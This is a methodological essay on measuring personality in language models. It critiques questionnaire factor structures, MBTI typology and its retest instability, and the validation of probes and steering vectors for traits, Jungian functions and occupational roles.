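The researchers acknowledge that a model may be more like an individual than a population, but argue that even then honesty-humility should correlate negatively with the dark traits. This doesn't follow, because a pattern found between people need not appear within one person, as Borsboom and his co-authors pointed out about trait models in general. The study is much better evidence against treating repeated runs as a sample of people.

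### Models as respondents

After rating the five inventories, Zierahn and colleagues gave the highest-rated one to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the total variance in scores. Four of the five dimensions also formed a single dimension, with correlations of at least .92.

Two factors that correlate at .92 share about 85 percent of their variance. If every item loads .8 on its own factor, two items for the same trait correlate at .64 (.8 × .8), and two items for different traits correlate at .59 (.8 × .8 × .92). A test whose items correlate almost as strongly across traits as within them can hardly support separate claims about traits such as a model's agreeableness and its conscientiousness.

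Response bias may have contributed to the merging, since *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* found that it dominates the differences between models. Training is another possible cause. Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and the results suggested that alignment training shifts scores toward socially desirable traits. This shift can make unrelated traits correlate in a sample that contains both kinds of model.

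Suppose half of the models are base models that average 3.2 on both agreeableness and conscientiousness, and the other half are tuned models that average 3.8 on both. Within each half, the two traits are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 0.08. The difference between the halves adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the variance of each trait and to their covariance, so across all models the traits correlate 0.09/(0.09 + 0.0064) = .93. An evaluator can test this explanation by analysing the tuned models separately. If the four dimensions remain merged, the mixture isn't the cause.

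### What a failed human structure rules out

These results are good evidence against assuming that a default model's Big Five scores mean what a person's scores mean. They don't show that models lack stable dimensions of their own, because the same statistical failure occurs in people.

*Heritability and Fitness Correlates of Personality in the Ache* tested the five-factor model on members of the Ache, an indigenous population in Paraguay. The fit was poor, with an RMSEA of .100 and a TLI, an index similar to the CFI, of .41. Reverse-keyed items sometimes correlated positively with the items they should have opposed. GPT-4's personas had an RMSEA of .12 and a TLI of .56 with earlier answers in view, so they fitted the human model better than the Ache did by TLI, though not by RMSEA. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questionnaires and the Ache analysis corrected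 for how people used the rating scale. Still, the Ache results would not justify concluding that the Ache have no personalities.

Personality may also have different dimensions in different populations. *Personality traits across countries* describes research with indigenous farmers in the Amazon, many of whom could not read a questionnaire. The researchers found two dimensions, prosociality and industriousness, instead of five. The same may be true of language models. Zierahn and colleagues suggest looking at properties such as how strictly a model follows instructions. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, derived five factors, including Deference and Verbosity, from 25 models.

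Finding the human trait structure in a model's output wouldn't show that the model has those traits. *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* (2024) analysed the probabilities that models assigned to trait adjectives and found that five dimensions corresponding to the Big Five explained 74.3 percent of the variance. Psychologists first found the Big Five in the words people use to describe each other, so a model trained on human text could reproduce them by learning which words go together. The result shows that models have learned these associations, but a model can learn that talkative people are often cheerful without being talkative or cheerful itself.

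### How many respondents are enough

Factor analysis needs many respondents because it depends on many correlations at once. When two items are unrelated, the standard error of their correlation is about 1/√n. With 25 models as respondents, this is .20, so chance can produce correlations of .4 in either direction. A 60-item test has 1,770 pairs of items. Even if none were related, about 88 pairs would correlate more strongly than that, and some of those correlations could look like a factor.

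*Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* cites a rule that a sample of 100 respondents is poor, 300 is good and 1,000 is excellent, but adds that the quality of the items matters more than the number of respondents. According to *Strengthening Early Nursing Practice*, about 200 respondents are usually enough if the factors explain 40 to 70 percent of each item's variance and each factor has three or four items, but a study may need 400 to 500 if the factors explain only about 30 percent and each has three items.

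A sample of related models provides less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If n models come from families of m members, and scores within a family correlate at ρ, the sample is equivalent to roughly n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) unrelated models. The 244 models from 49 families average about five per family, so with ρ = .5 they would be equivalent to about 244/3 = 81 unrelated models. Running each model again does not add respondents.

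Small differences between models also weaken the observed correlations between items, because error makes up a larger share of the variance. If two items are equally reliable, their observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the reliability. In the earlier generalizability theory example, one run of one prompt had a reliability of .14, so a true correlation of .64 would appear as .09. Averaging three runs of each of ten prompts raised the reliability to .75, so the same correlation would appear as .48. The evaluator should therefore average each model's answers over several prompts before the factor analysis.

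There may not be 200 unrelated model families. If there aren't, evaluators can support a claim about the dimensions of default models only when the structure has few factors and high loadings, because small samples can be enough for such a structure. They should repeat the analysis, leaving out one family at a time, and check that the loadings stay similar.

Personas are easier to obtain. A reasonable design uses at least 300 different ones, described without trait words or phrases from the test, and repeats the analysis in a second model. Each persona counts once, however many ways the evaluator words it. The same number of people should answer the same items, because the structure usually found in humans may also fail to appear in a sample of that size.

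## What the record of personality type tests warns against

Factor analysis describes how people differ by degree. Some popular tests sort people into types instead, and researchers have begun to steer language models toward those types. The best known of these tests is the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI). Katharine Briggs and her daughter Isabel Myers, neither of whom was a psychologist, completed the first version in 1943. They built on the Swiss psychiatrist Carl Jung's idea that people prefer one of two opposite ways of using their minds. The test covers four such pairs, called dichotomies:

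- Extraversion (E) or introversion (I): getting energy from the outside world or from one's own thoughts
- Sensing (S) or intuition (N): trusting concrete facts or looking for patterns and possibilities
- Thinking (T) or feeling (F): deciding by logic or by personal values and the effect on people
- Judging (J) or perceiving (P): wanting things settled or keeping options open

The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) assigns each person one letter from each of four pairs, which gives 16 types, such as INTJ or ESFP. *Creating Clarity*, a 2018 white paper from the test's publisher, The Myers-Briggs Company, reports that people use the MBTI in 115 countries and that 88 of the Fortune 100 companies had used it in the previous five years.

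### What a type adds to a scale

Any scale can be cut in two, but calling people over 170 centimetres "tall" and everyone else "short" doesn't create two kinds of people. A claim that personality types exist needs evidence that a scale alone wouldn't produce. For example, scores might form separate clusters, with few people in between. People should also keep their type when they retake the test, and the letters in a type should interact, meaning that the effect of one letter depends on the others.

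Suppose introverts read 4 more books a year than extraverts, and intuitive people read 6 more than sensing people. If these effects add up, introverted intuitive people read 10 more than extraverted sensing people, and two separate scales predict this as well as a type does. If the difference is 20, the combination has an effect beyond the two separate ones.

Hicks (1984), in *Conceptual and Empirical Analysis of Some Assumptions of an Explicitly Typological Theory*, argued that psychologists put too much weight on clusters. Hicks's example was Type A behaviour, a driven and impatient style that researchers had linked to heart disease. If scores for it had a single peak, but people just above the midpoint had as many heart attacks as people at the top, and far more than people just below the midpoint, it would be reasonable to speak of two types. On this view, the telling evidence for types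 is a sudden change at the midpoint in how scores relate to something outside the test.

### Clusters, breaks and interactions in people

MBTI scores sometimes have two or more peaks in particular groups. Lord (1958), in *Multimodal Score Distributions on the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator*, devised a significance test to check whether chance could explain the peaks. Scoring rules can also create a gap between the two sides of a dichotomy. Under the older rules, as Hicks describes them, the scorer totaled the points for each side, doubled the difference and added 1. Someone with 9 points for extraversion and 8 for introversion scored E3, and someone with the reverse scored I3. Nobody could score 0, because the rules assigned ties to one side.

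Hicks tested for breaks with 104 employees of a rural school system in the southern United States, half of them sensing and half intuitive. The outside measures were the number of books they said they read in a year and whether they had a library card. The sensing–intuition scores did not have two peaks, though their distribution was flatter than a normal one. Hicks found a sharp break at the midpoint of that scale for both measures, and at the midpoint of extraversion–introversion for one. Interactions between the scales were weak. The breaks are evidence for the theory, but they come from one small sample and one kind of behaviour.

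*Reinterpreting the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator from the perspective of the five-factor model* (McCrae and Costa, 1989) compared the MBTI with self-ratings and peer ratings on a Big Five inventory in 468 people aged 19 to 93. McCrae and Costa found no support for true dichotomies or distinct types. The MBTI measured four fairly independent dimensions, each of which captured part of a Big Five trait. They concluded that either Jung's theory is wrong or the MBTI doesn't put it into practice adequately.

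A later meta-analysis, presented in The Myers-Briggs Company's FAQ, supports the overlap. It pooled seven samples totaling 2,243 people and corrected the correlations for measurement error. The table omits their signs, which depend only on which letter gets the higher score.

| MBTI scale | Closest Big Five trait | Correlation | Next-highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion–introversion | Extraversion | .79 | .27 (neuroticism) |
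| Sensing–intuition | Openness | .65 | .22 (conscientiousness) |
| Thinking–feeling | Agreeableness | .42 | .26 (conscientiousness) |
| Judging–perceiving | Conscientiousness | .53 | .25 (openness) |

This is respectable convergent and discriminant evidence for the scales, though it is weaker for thinking–feeling, which shares only about 18 percent of its variance with agreeableness. No MBTI scale corresponds to neuroticism. The company argues that anyone who calls the MBTI invalid may have to call the Big Five invalid too. That would be a good reply to the claim that the scales measure nothing, but McCrae and Costa objected to the types, and correlations like these would look much the same whether or not people fall into types.

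*Creating Clarity* nevertheless cites correlations with other tests as evidence that the dichotomies aren't artificial. It also compares them to handedness, arguing that people use both hands but prefer one, and that the MBTI identifies the preference while the Big Five measures how much people use each hand. But most people nearly always write with the same hand, so counting how often they write with each would reveal two separate groups. McCrae and Costa looked for such a division in MBTI scores and didn't find it.

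In another of the company's studies, 1,886 people rated how well descriptions of various types fitted them. For all 16 types, people on average rated their own type's description highest, which counts against the charge that the descriptions are as vague as horoscopes. But for 13 of the types, ratings rose steadily with the number of letters the described type shared with the person's own. Four scales whose effects add up would also produce that pattern, so it doesn't show that a type is more than the sum of its letters.

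### Why reliable scales can give unstable types

Critics often point out that half of the people who retake the MBTI within five weeks get a different type. The Myers-Briggs Company traces this figure to a 1979 study, cited in a 1993 critique by the psychologist David Pittenger, and objects that the study used a version of the test that has since been retired. The company reports that 65 percent of people kept all four letters over four weeks on the 1998 version, but it puts the share at just over half for the current international version.

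The test's main defence is that its scales are reliable. Among 16,773 people who took the current version, Cronbach's alpha was .87 to .89. Among 1,721 who retook it within 15 weeks, scores on the four scales correlated .81 to .86 with their earlier scores. These values are about as good as those of Big Five inventories.

Both sides can be right, because a small change in a score near the cut changes the letter. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution, that the cut is at the median, and that scores from two sittings correlate at r. In standard units, the second score is

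X₂ = rX₁ + √(1 − r²) × Z

where Z is a normally distributed error that is independent of X₁. Now plot each person as a point, with X₁ on the horizontal axis and Z on the vertical one. The points spread evenly in all directions around the centre. One line through the centre separates the two letters at the first sitting, and another separates them at the second. The angle between the lines is arccos(r), so the share of people who fall between them and change letters is arccos(r)/π. Everyone else keeps their letter:

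P(same letter) = 1 − arccos(r)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For r = .85, this gives 1/2 + 1.016/3.142 = .82. If the four letters are independent and equally reliable, the chance of keeping all of them is this probability to the fourth power, or 46 percent.

| Retest correlation r | Keeps one letter | Keeps all four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6% |
| .14 | 54% | 9% |
| .75 | 77% | 35% |
| .85 | 82% | 46% |
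| .95 | 90% | 65% |
| .99 | 95% | 83% |

Even at a correlation of .99, about one person in six would change type. With the company's correlations for the current version, the formula predicts that 43 percent keep their type, somewhat fewer than the company observed. The difference may arise because the formula assumes that scores are normally distributed and that the cut is at the median. A flatter distribution, like the one Hicks found, puts fewer people near the cut, and a cut away from the median leaves more people on the larger side, where they are less likely to change type.

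The chance that a person's letter changes on a retest depends heavily on how close their first score was to the cut. At r = .85, someone who scores 0.1 standard deviations above the cut has a 56 percent chance of keeping the letter, while someone one standard deviation above it has a 95 percent chance. This fits the company's report that when people change one letter, it is usually the one that was least clear.

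The company also complains, fairly, that nobody holds other tests to this standard. If psychologists split each Big Five scale at the median, only 38 percent of people would keep all five letters on a retest, assuming a retest correlation of .85 for each scale. The split causes this instability, whichever items the test uses. It also weakens a score's relationship with everything else. After a median split of a normal distribution, the letter correlates √(2/π) = .80 with the original score. A scale that correlates .50 with an outcome would correlate only .40 as a letter, and would explain 16 percent of the outcome's variance instead of 25 percent.

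Personality types would work even less well for language models than for people. In the earlier example, one run of one prompt had a reliability of .14. At that level, a model would get the same type twice only 9 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent by chance. Types also misrepresent steering effects. With a cutoff of 50 on a 100-point scale, a vector that raises extraversion from 49 to 51 changes the type from introvert to extravert, while one that raises it from 5 to 48 leaves the type unchanged.

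### Giving models types

If most models fall on the same side of a cutoff, the resulting letter doesn't distinguish them from one another. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) used Claude Opus 4.1 as a judge to assign MBTI-like types to 18 models. The judge classified 11 as ISTJ and five as ESTJ. All 18 received an S, and all but one received a T. Pei and colleagues suggest this is because training rewards clear, logical and decisive answers, which is plausible. But the types came from a single judge, which also typed itself, so the clustering may partly reflect how that judge applies the labels.

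Prompts can produce much more varied types. In *Psychologically Enhanced AI Agents*, Besta, Chandran and colleagues (2025) told agents to adopt each of the 16 types, hoping to match agents to tasks. Some prompts were as short as "Respond from an ISFP perspective", while others described the type in detail. The researchers then gave GPT-4o mini a 60-item test from the website 16Personalities, asking each item five times. The agents' scores separated clearly on three of the dichotomies and less clearly on sensing–intuition.

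The check was easy to pass because the prompt included, along with each question, four examples of the target type's views, one for each dichotomy. A model that scores as an introvert after reading an introvert's opinions has followed its instructions, but this is weak evidence that it has acquired a trait. The researchers also did not use the MBTI itself, which is a separate, copyrighted test.

Besta and colleagues also measured behaviour, which is stronger evidence than another questionnaire. In one experiment, GPT-4o agents repeatedly played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Agents with a Thinking type betrayed the other player in about 90 percent of rounds, and Feeling types in about 50 percent. Introverted agents did what they had announced in 54 percent of rounds, and extraverted ones in 33 percent.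 In another experiment, a judge model rated stories by Feeling types as more emotional and personal than those by Thinking types.

The prompts changed what the agents did, but each comparison looks at one letter, averaged over the other three, so none depends on there being 16 types. An instruction to decide by logic and ignore feelings might have produced the same betrayals without any mention of personality. To support the typology, the researchers would have to show that a combination such as INTJ has an effect beyond the separate effects of its four letters.

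Besta and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists have criticised the MBTI's validity and reliability, citing Stein and Swan among others. They chose it partly because people use it widely and value it for judging who suits which task. Yet The Myers-Briggs Company, which publishes the test, warns against using it to assign people to roles or teams, and *Creating Clarity* concedes that no evidence shows particular types do better in particular careers. Besta and colleagues also answer the critics by treating the four dichotomies as continuous scales. This is sensible, but it abandons the types, and the publisher rejects this reading of the test.

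The MBTI is easy for a model to imitate because descriptions of its types are common and it is clear what its items measure. The publisher gives this clarity as one reason employers shouldn't use the test for hiring, since applicants could fake their answers. We can learn little about a test's validity from how easy it is to imitate. A model could probably answer an astrology questionnaire consistently as a Scorpio, and recognisably differently as a Leo, which would show that it knows what astrologers write about those signs.

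### Steering along Jungian functions

Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, avoided types altogether. They scored models separately on eight "functions", which are thinking, feeling, sensing and intuition, each in an introverted and an extraverted form. For example, extraverted intuition (Ne) means exploring possibilities, and introverted thinking (Ti) means checking ideas for logical consistency. The researchers built a steering vector for each function as follows:

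1. Llama 3.1 70B played more than 2,100 fictional characters, from King Claudius to Aladdin, and wrote a short self-description for each. The prompt included ten traits taken from people's ratings of that character.
2. Three smaller models played the characters and filled in a Jungian questionnaire. Each character received eight scores between 0 and 100.
3. For each function, the researchers picked the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring characters. They recorded a model's activations while it answered five open questions as each character, and subtracted the low group's average from the high group's.
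4. They added the resulting vector to the model's activations without assigning it a character, and gave it the questionnaire again.

The table shows the functions with the widest and narrowest ranges of scores in each model.

| Model | Widest range (unsteered score) | Narrowest range (unsteered score) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Extraverted feeling, 39.7 to 92.4 (81.6) | Extraverted thinking, 69.8 to 81.5 (78.2) |
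| Qwen3 8B | Extraverted thinking, 62.0 to 87.1 (77.1) | Introverted feeling, 65.2 to 74.9 (73.2) |
| Gemma 3 4B | Extraverted intuition, 36.0 to 86.0 (81.4) | Introverted thinking, 71.1 to 82.0 (78.2) |

Continuous scores show these effects in a way that type letters wouldn't. Most of the change was downward. No function rose more than 10.8 points above its unsteered level in any model, partly because the unsteered scores were already high.

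The main weakness of the design is that the researchers used the same questionnaire to select the characters, guide the choice of layer and steering strength, and measure the result. If its introverted thinking items measured something else, such as self-confidence, the researchers would have selected confident characters, extracted a direction for confidence and reported successful control of introverted thinking.

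The scoring formula adds a second problem. With P as the mean answer to the forward-keyed items and N as the mean answer to the reverse-keyed ones, a function's score is

w = 0.7P + 0.3(6 − N)

score = 100 × (w − 1)/4

An agreement bias of b raises both means by b, so it raises w by 0.7b − 0.3b = 0.4b and the score by 10b. A bias of one scale point therefore adds about 10 points to the score, nearly as much as the largest rise in the study.

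A model that ignores the questions and repeats one answer can also get very different scores, depending on the answer. Answering 1 to every item yields a score of 30 on every function, answering 2 yields 40, and answering 5 yields 70. Of the 24 lowest scores in the study, one for each function in each model, 21 fall between 30 and 70. A vector could therefore lower a score from 82 to 40 by making the model less inclined toward that function, or by disrupting the model until it answers 2 to every item. The researchers dropped settings in which fewer than 80 percent of the answer sheets were readable, but this check would not catch a model that answers 2 to every item, because its answer sheets are still readable.

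None of this shows that the vectors merely caused agreement or confusion. Reporting P and N separately would help test that possibility, as would steering with random directions. Zai and colleagues report neither a random-direction control for the questionnaire scores nor an outside criterion. They acknowledge that higher scores show only that a model reports a function more strongly, and that people might not notice the function in its answers.

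They make modest claims about Jung too. They kept Jungian terms out of the prompts, ignored 12 questions that leaned toward MBTI theory, and say their results aren't evidence for Jungian theory. But they see a resemblance to it in the geometry of the vectors, where the two thinking functions lie close together and point away from the two feeling functions. Some of this opposition may be built into the questionnaire. One of its reverse-keyed items for introverted feeling describes becoming obsessed with organising and controlling the external world under stress, which sounds like a caricature of extraverted thinking. Agreeing with that item lowers the feeling score.

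The study also bears on whether combinations of functions have effects of their own. For 12 pairs of functions, the researchers added each character's two scores, picked the characters with the highest and lowest sums, and extracted a joint direction u₁₂. They then looked for the weights that brought a sum of the two single directions as close to it as possible:

u₁₂ = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + r

Here r is the residual, the part of the joint direction that the single ones can't reproduce. Since u₁₂ has length 1, the residual's length is 0 for a perfect match and close to 1 for a random vector. The average length was 0.38 in Llama, 0.35 in Qwen and 0.19 in Gemma. When the researchers used the single directions of unrelated functions instead, the averages were 0.77, 0.77 and 0.38. Extraverted intuition combined with introverted sensing had the worst match, with residual lengths of 0.60 to 0.68.

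Single directions thus account for much of each joint direction. Some of this match is expected, because characters with a high sum tend to score high on both functions, so the groups behind the three directions probably overlap. The residual doesn't by itself show that a combination is more than its parts, as a typology would claim, because each direction comes from only 20 characters and five questions, and noise alone leaves a residual. If two estimates of the same direction had a cosine similarity of .93, the residual would be √(1 − .93²) = 0.37, about the average residual in Llama and Qwen.

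Extracting each joint direction twice, from different characters, would show how much of the residual is noise. Zai and colleagues also didn't test whether the weighted sum steers a model the same way as the joint direction. If both had the same effect on a model's answers, two separate scales would be enough to describe the combination, and the residual would be irrelevant to personality.

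## Checking that a probe or vector has found the trait

Zai and colleagues named each direction after a Jungian function because the characters used to derive it had scored high on a questionnaire about that function. The name doesn't establish what the direction represents, whether researchers use it as a probe or a steering vector.

### How a probe can succeed without the trait

A probe may memorise its training examples. A linear probe has one weight for each entry in an activation, typically about 4,000 in a model with 8 billion parameters. With fewer examples than weights, it can almost always fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. High accuracy on the training examples therefore doesn't show that the probe has found the trait, so researchers test it on new examples.

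New examples are little help if they have too much in common with the old ones. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read a word's part of speech. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" always counted as one category and "run" as another, and trained the same kind of probe on these labels. Nothing in grammar explains the random labels, so a probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang then compared the two results:

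selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

Popular probes with a hidden layer had low selectivity because they learned random labels almost as well as real ones. Linear probes were more selective.

In personality research, the random labels go to characters instead of words. Suppose a model plays 40 characters, and a probe trained to tell the extraverts from the introverts is right 95 percent of the time on new answers from the same characters. The researcher then labels each character at random and retrains the probe. If it is still right 93 percent of the time, selectivity (the difference between the two accuracies) is only 2 points, and the probe has probably learned to recognise characters. Accuracy of 55 percent on the random labels would put selectivity at 40 points. A stricter test is to leave some characters out of training and test the probe on them,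 since memorising the training characters doesn't help it classify new ones.

High selectivity doesn't rule out that a probe has learned a cue that accompanies the trait throughout the data. If every extraverted answer contains an exclamation mark, the probe can rely on punctuation. Random labels are unrelated to both punctuation and extraversion, so the probe still does much better on the real labels than on the random ones, and selectivity stays high.

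In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) came across such a cue. For each trait, they wrote 1,000 short first-person statements, half expressing the trait and half its opposite, and recorded the activations of 14 models with two prompts. The first prompt asked whether a statement such as "I like to see the best in others" described the model, and the researchers filled in "Yes" or "No" as the answer. The second said "Tell me about yourself", and they filled in the statement itself as the answer.

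Probes trained on the Yes/No activations classified new examples perfectly for every model, layer and trait. Probes trained on the statements were perfect in only 0.60 percent of cases, though many of the others may still have been fairly accurate. Blas and colleagues attribute the clean separation to the meaning of the words "Yes" and "No", which a probe can tell apart without detecting a trait such as agreeableness.

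The perfect accuracy was also a poor guide to steering. Because the Yes/No activations separated so cleanly, Blas and colleagues built all their probe-based steering vectors from them. They also computed a difference-of-means vector from each kind of activation, which allows the two kinds of data to be compared. In open-ended scenarios, the statement-based vector had the strongest effect of six methods in 89.5 percent of comparisons, while the Yes/No vector did so in 1.2 percent. That gap is probably inflated, because the classifier that scored the answers was trained on the same statements used to compute the statement-based vector. But the statement-based vector also led on a multiple-choice inventory that did not use the classifier, by 47.3 to 28.6 percent.

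A researcher can stop the answer word alone from predicting the trait label by presenting every statement with both "Yes" and "No". Answering "Yes" to a friendly statement and "No" to an unfriendly one both express agreeableness, so each label includes both answers. Reverse-keyed items serve the same purpose in a questionnaire.

### Reading a trait better than changing it

Frising and Balcells, whose forced-choice test came up earlier, had Llama 3.3 70B fill in the 50-item IPIP inventory as 406 fictional characters and explain each answer. They then put these explanations into the prompt, asked ten everyday questions, and recorded the activations. For each trait and layer, linear regression gave them the direction w that best predicted the trait score s from the activation a:

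s = w·a + b + e

Here b is a constant and e is the error. Each regression used activations averaged across all characters with the same score. A ten-item scale has only 41 possible totals, so each regression had at most 41 data points for thousands of weights, and even a perfect fit would have been weak evidence that it had found the trait.

Their test with trait adjectives is more informative. The directions cleanly separated adjectives for the high end of each trait from those for the low end, especially in the middle and late layers, so they picked up more than the questionnaire's wording. But the prompts still described a personality outright, so the directions may reflect only what the model knows about trait words.

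The same directions worked less well for steering the model. They changed which statements it picked in the forced-choice test, but the effect vanished at every steering strength once the prompt also described an extraverted character. Frising and Balcells saw little change in answers to open questions, though they judged these only by reading them. Steering more strongly turned the model's output into gibberish.

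One possible reason is that the best direction for reading a trait isn't always the best one for changing it. Suppose extraversion moves a model's activation along (1, 0), and longer answers move it along (1, 1). A good probe has to ignore length, so it can use the weights (1, −1), which give 1 for extraversion and 1 − 1 = 0 for length. But adding (1, −1) to the activation also lowers its second entry, which a real increase in extraversion would not do.

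### Five tests on occupational roles

The most complete set of tests so far is for vectors that represent occupations. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) extracts vectors for six roles, including a mergers lawyer, a professor of corporate law and a cashier. The method is close to the one used for persona vectors, so the same tests apply to traits.

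Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B answered 90 questions in each role, 15 from the role's own field and 75 from the fields of the other roles. For each question, the researchers subtracted the activation under the default prompt from the activation under the role prompt. They averaged the differences within each group of questions, then averaged the two results to get the role's vector. They later added the vector to a model without a role prompt and counted an answer as a success if it was coherent and a judge model gave it full marks for expressing the role.

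Researchers usually compare two directions u and v by their cosine:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| × |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The table gives the main results at a temperature of 1.

| Measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between repeated extractions of a role, lowest and highest role | .92 to .98 | .91 to .95 |
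| Angle between the mergers lawyer and the law professor | 49° to 53° | 37° |
| Cosine between vectors from related and unrelated questions, same role | .79 | .77 |
| The same, different roles | .37 | .55 |
| Change in success rate with the role vector | +22.8 points | +0.2 points |
| Change in success rate with a random vector | +2.4 points | −1.1 points |

### Repeating the extraction

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues extracted each vector 30 times, and the results agreed closely. At a temperature of 0, the average cosine for each role was at least .995, but the model gives almost the same answers every time at that setting, so this figure is not evidence of stability.

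They also split the 30 extractions into random halves and compared the two averages, whose cosine was at least .993. This adds little to the figures in the table. If single extractions have an average cosine of c with each other, averages of 15 should have a cosine of

15c / (1 + 14c)

For c = .915, the lowest average for any role in Qwen, the formula gives .994, which is what the researchers found. Psychologists use it to predict how much more reliable a longer version of a test will be.

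An average can be stable even if the examples behind it disagree. Joschka Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), measured this disagreement in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. (This is not the Braun who studied acquiescence.) Each question gives one difference between two activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences.

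When the differences point in different directions, they partly cancel. The vectors (3, 4) and (3, −4) each have a length of 5, but their average, (3, 0), has a length of 3. In the datasets where Braun's steering worked best, a single difference was typically about twice as long as the average of all the differences. In the worst datasets, it was more than four times as long. Datasets whose differences agreed more in direction also tended to show larger steering effects and fewer questions on which the vector backfired.

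Braun's vectors made the intended answer less likely on 29 to 43 percent of the test questions, depending on how they were built, even though their average effect was positive. In individual datasets, the share ranged from 3 to 50 percent. An evaluator should therefore report both a vector's average effect and how often it works. High agreement among the differences doesn't prove that the vector has found the trait, because they may all share an irrelevant feature, such as longer answers.

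### Changing the contrast prompts

Repeating an extraction with the same prompts doesn't test whether the result depends on their wording, and rerunning a questionnaire with one prompt has the same weakness. The 30 extractions by Sampedro Mazon and colleagues varied the sampling of the answers, so they don't show the effect of rewording the role descriptions.

Braun's thesis shows how much the choice of prompts can change a vector. It compares seven kinds of contrast prompt, which differ in whether they include an instruction, worked examples or a filled-in answer. With several hundred questions, two vectors from the same kind of prompt had a cosine similarity above .99. Vectors from different kinds had similarities between .07 and .86. Part of the difference arises because Braun recorded some activations at the filled-in answer and others just before an answer began.

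Vectors from all seven prompt types had similar average effects, and a dataset that was easy to steer with one was usually easy to steer with the others. Braun concludes that each vector is a different linear approximation of the same behaviour, which the model represents in a more complicated way. But the vectors often helped on different questions, and for some pairs of prompt types the effects on individual questions were negatively correlated. Vectors with the same average effect may therefore be doing different things.

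Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, found a similar pattern for the trait "evil" in OLMo-3 7B, an open model. They brought out the trait in three ways: by describing an evil character, by giving that character lines in a dialogue, and by having the model continue a story. Every pair of the resulting vectors had a cosine below .5, so they were more than 60 degrees apart. Yet all three vectors raised the judge's score for evil, by an average of 10 to 13 points out of 100, from a starting level below 2.

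The vectors also produced different kinds of evil. Sadism, for example, became very rare with the dialogue vector. The choice of judge mattered much less than the prompt format. When a second judge model selected the answers for extraction, the new vectors had cosines of at least .93 with the old ones for the same prompt format. A researcher who had tried only one format and two judges might have concluded that evil has a single direction.

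An evaluator should extract a vector for the same trait from each of several differently worded sets of prompts and report the cosine similarities between the vectors. If the similarities are low, it helps to split each vector into the part they all share and the rest, and steer with each part separately. If the shared part produces most of the change in the model's behavior, the vectors may represent one trait mixed with irrelevant features that differ between prompt sets.

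### Persona vectors during pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also examined how early such directions appear. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They extracted vectors for "evil", "sycophantic", "impolite" and "humorous" from 17 saved versions of OLMo-3. Usable vectors existed after about 0.22 percent of pretraining; before then, the model couldn't write coherently enough for the method to work. The humour vector developed later than the others and remained weak.

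Vectors from early versions of the model could still steer the finished chat model, and the results largely held for a second model, Apertus-8B. This is good evidence that the later training that turns a model into an assistant doesn't create these directions from nothing. It also fits Marks and colleagues' account of the Assistant character.

It is weaker evidence that the direction itself stays fixed. The earliest vectors had a cosine of about .3 with the final ones, so only about 9 percent of their squared length (.3²) lay along the final direction. That part may account for their effect. The prompts also described Alex in the third person, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues may have found a direction for text about evil people, which the chat model then applies to itself.

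### Random vectors of equal size

In Qwen, the role vector raised the success rate from 9.3 to 32.0 percent. A random vector of the same length raised it by 2.4 points (95 percent interval −0.6 to +5.4), so disturbing the model's activations doesn't by itself explain the gain.

Comparing the real vector with a random one is necessary, but the real vector can easily outperform it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to any particular direction, including any the model uses. Moskvoretskii and colleagues added a harder control. They took the answers used to compute the real vector, swapped the labels "evil" and "not evil" at random, and calculated the difference of means again. This is the steering equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's control task. Across the four traits, the real vectors had three to ten times the effect of either control.

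Shuffling, like selectivity, doesn't rule out confounds. If the evil answers were also shorter, shuffling would remove the difference in length along with the difference in evil. To rule out length, the evaluator has to match the two sets of answers for length, or extract a vector for short answers and show that it doesn't have the same effect.

### Close neighbours and unrelated questions

A vector for one trait should differ from the vectors for similar traits. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues chose the roles of a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law because the two know much the same things but approach them differently. The angle between the two roles' vectors was about 50 degrees in Qwen and 37 in Llama. Repeated extractions of the same role were closer together, with an average cosine that corresponds to about 25 degrees or less for every role. Every extraction was also closer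 to the average for its own role than to the average for any other role.

That comparison isn't quite enough, since any two prompts will produce somewhat different activations. The angle between the vectors for two roles should also exceed the angle between vectors for two descriptions of the same role. We can't assume this, because the three vectors for "evil" in the study by Moskvoretskii and colleagues were further apart than those for the lawyer and the professor, although the models and methods differ too much for a direct comparison. For extraversion, one could test whether two wordings of "outgoing" give vectors closer to each other than to a vector for "cheerful".

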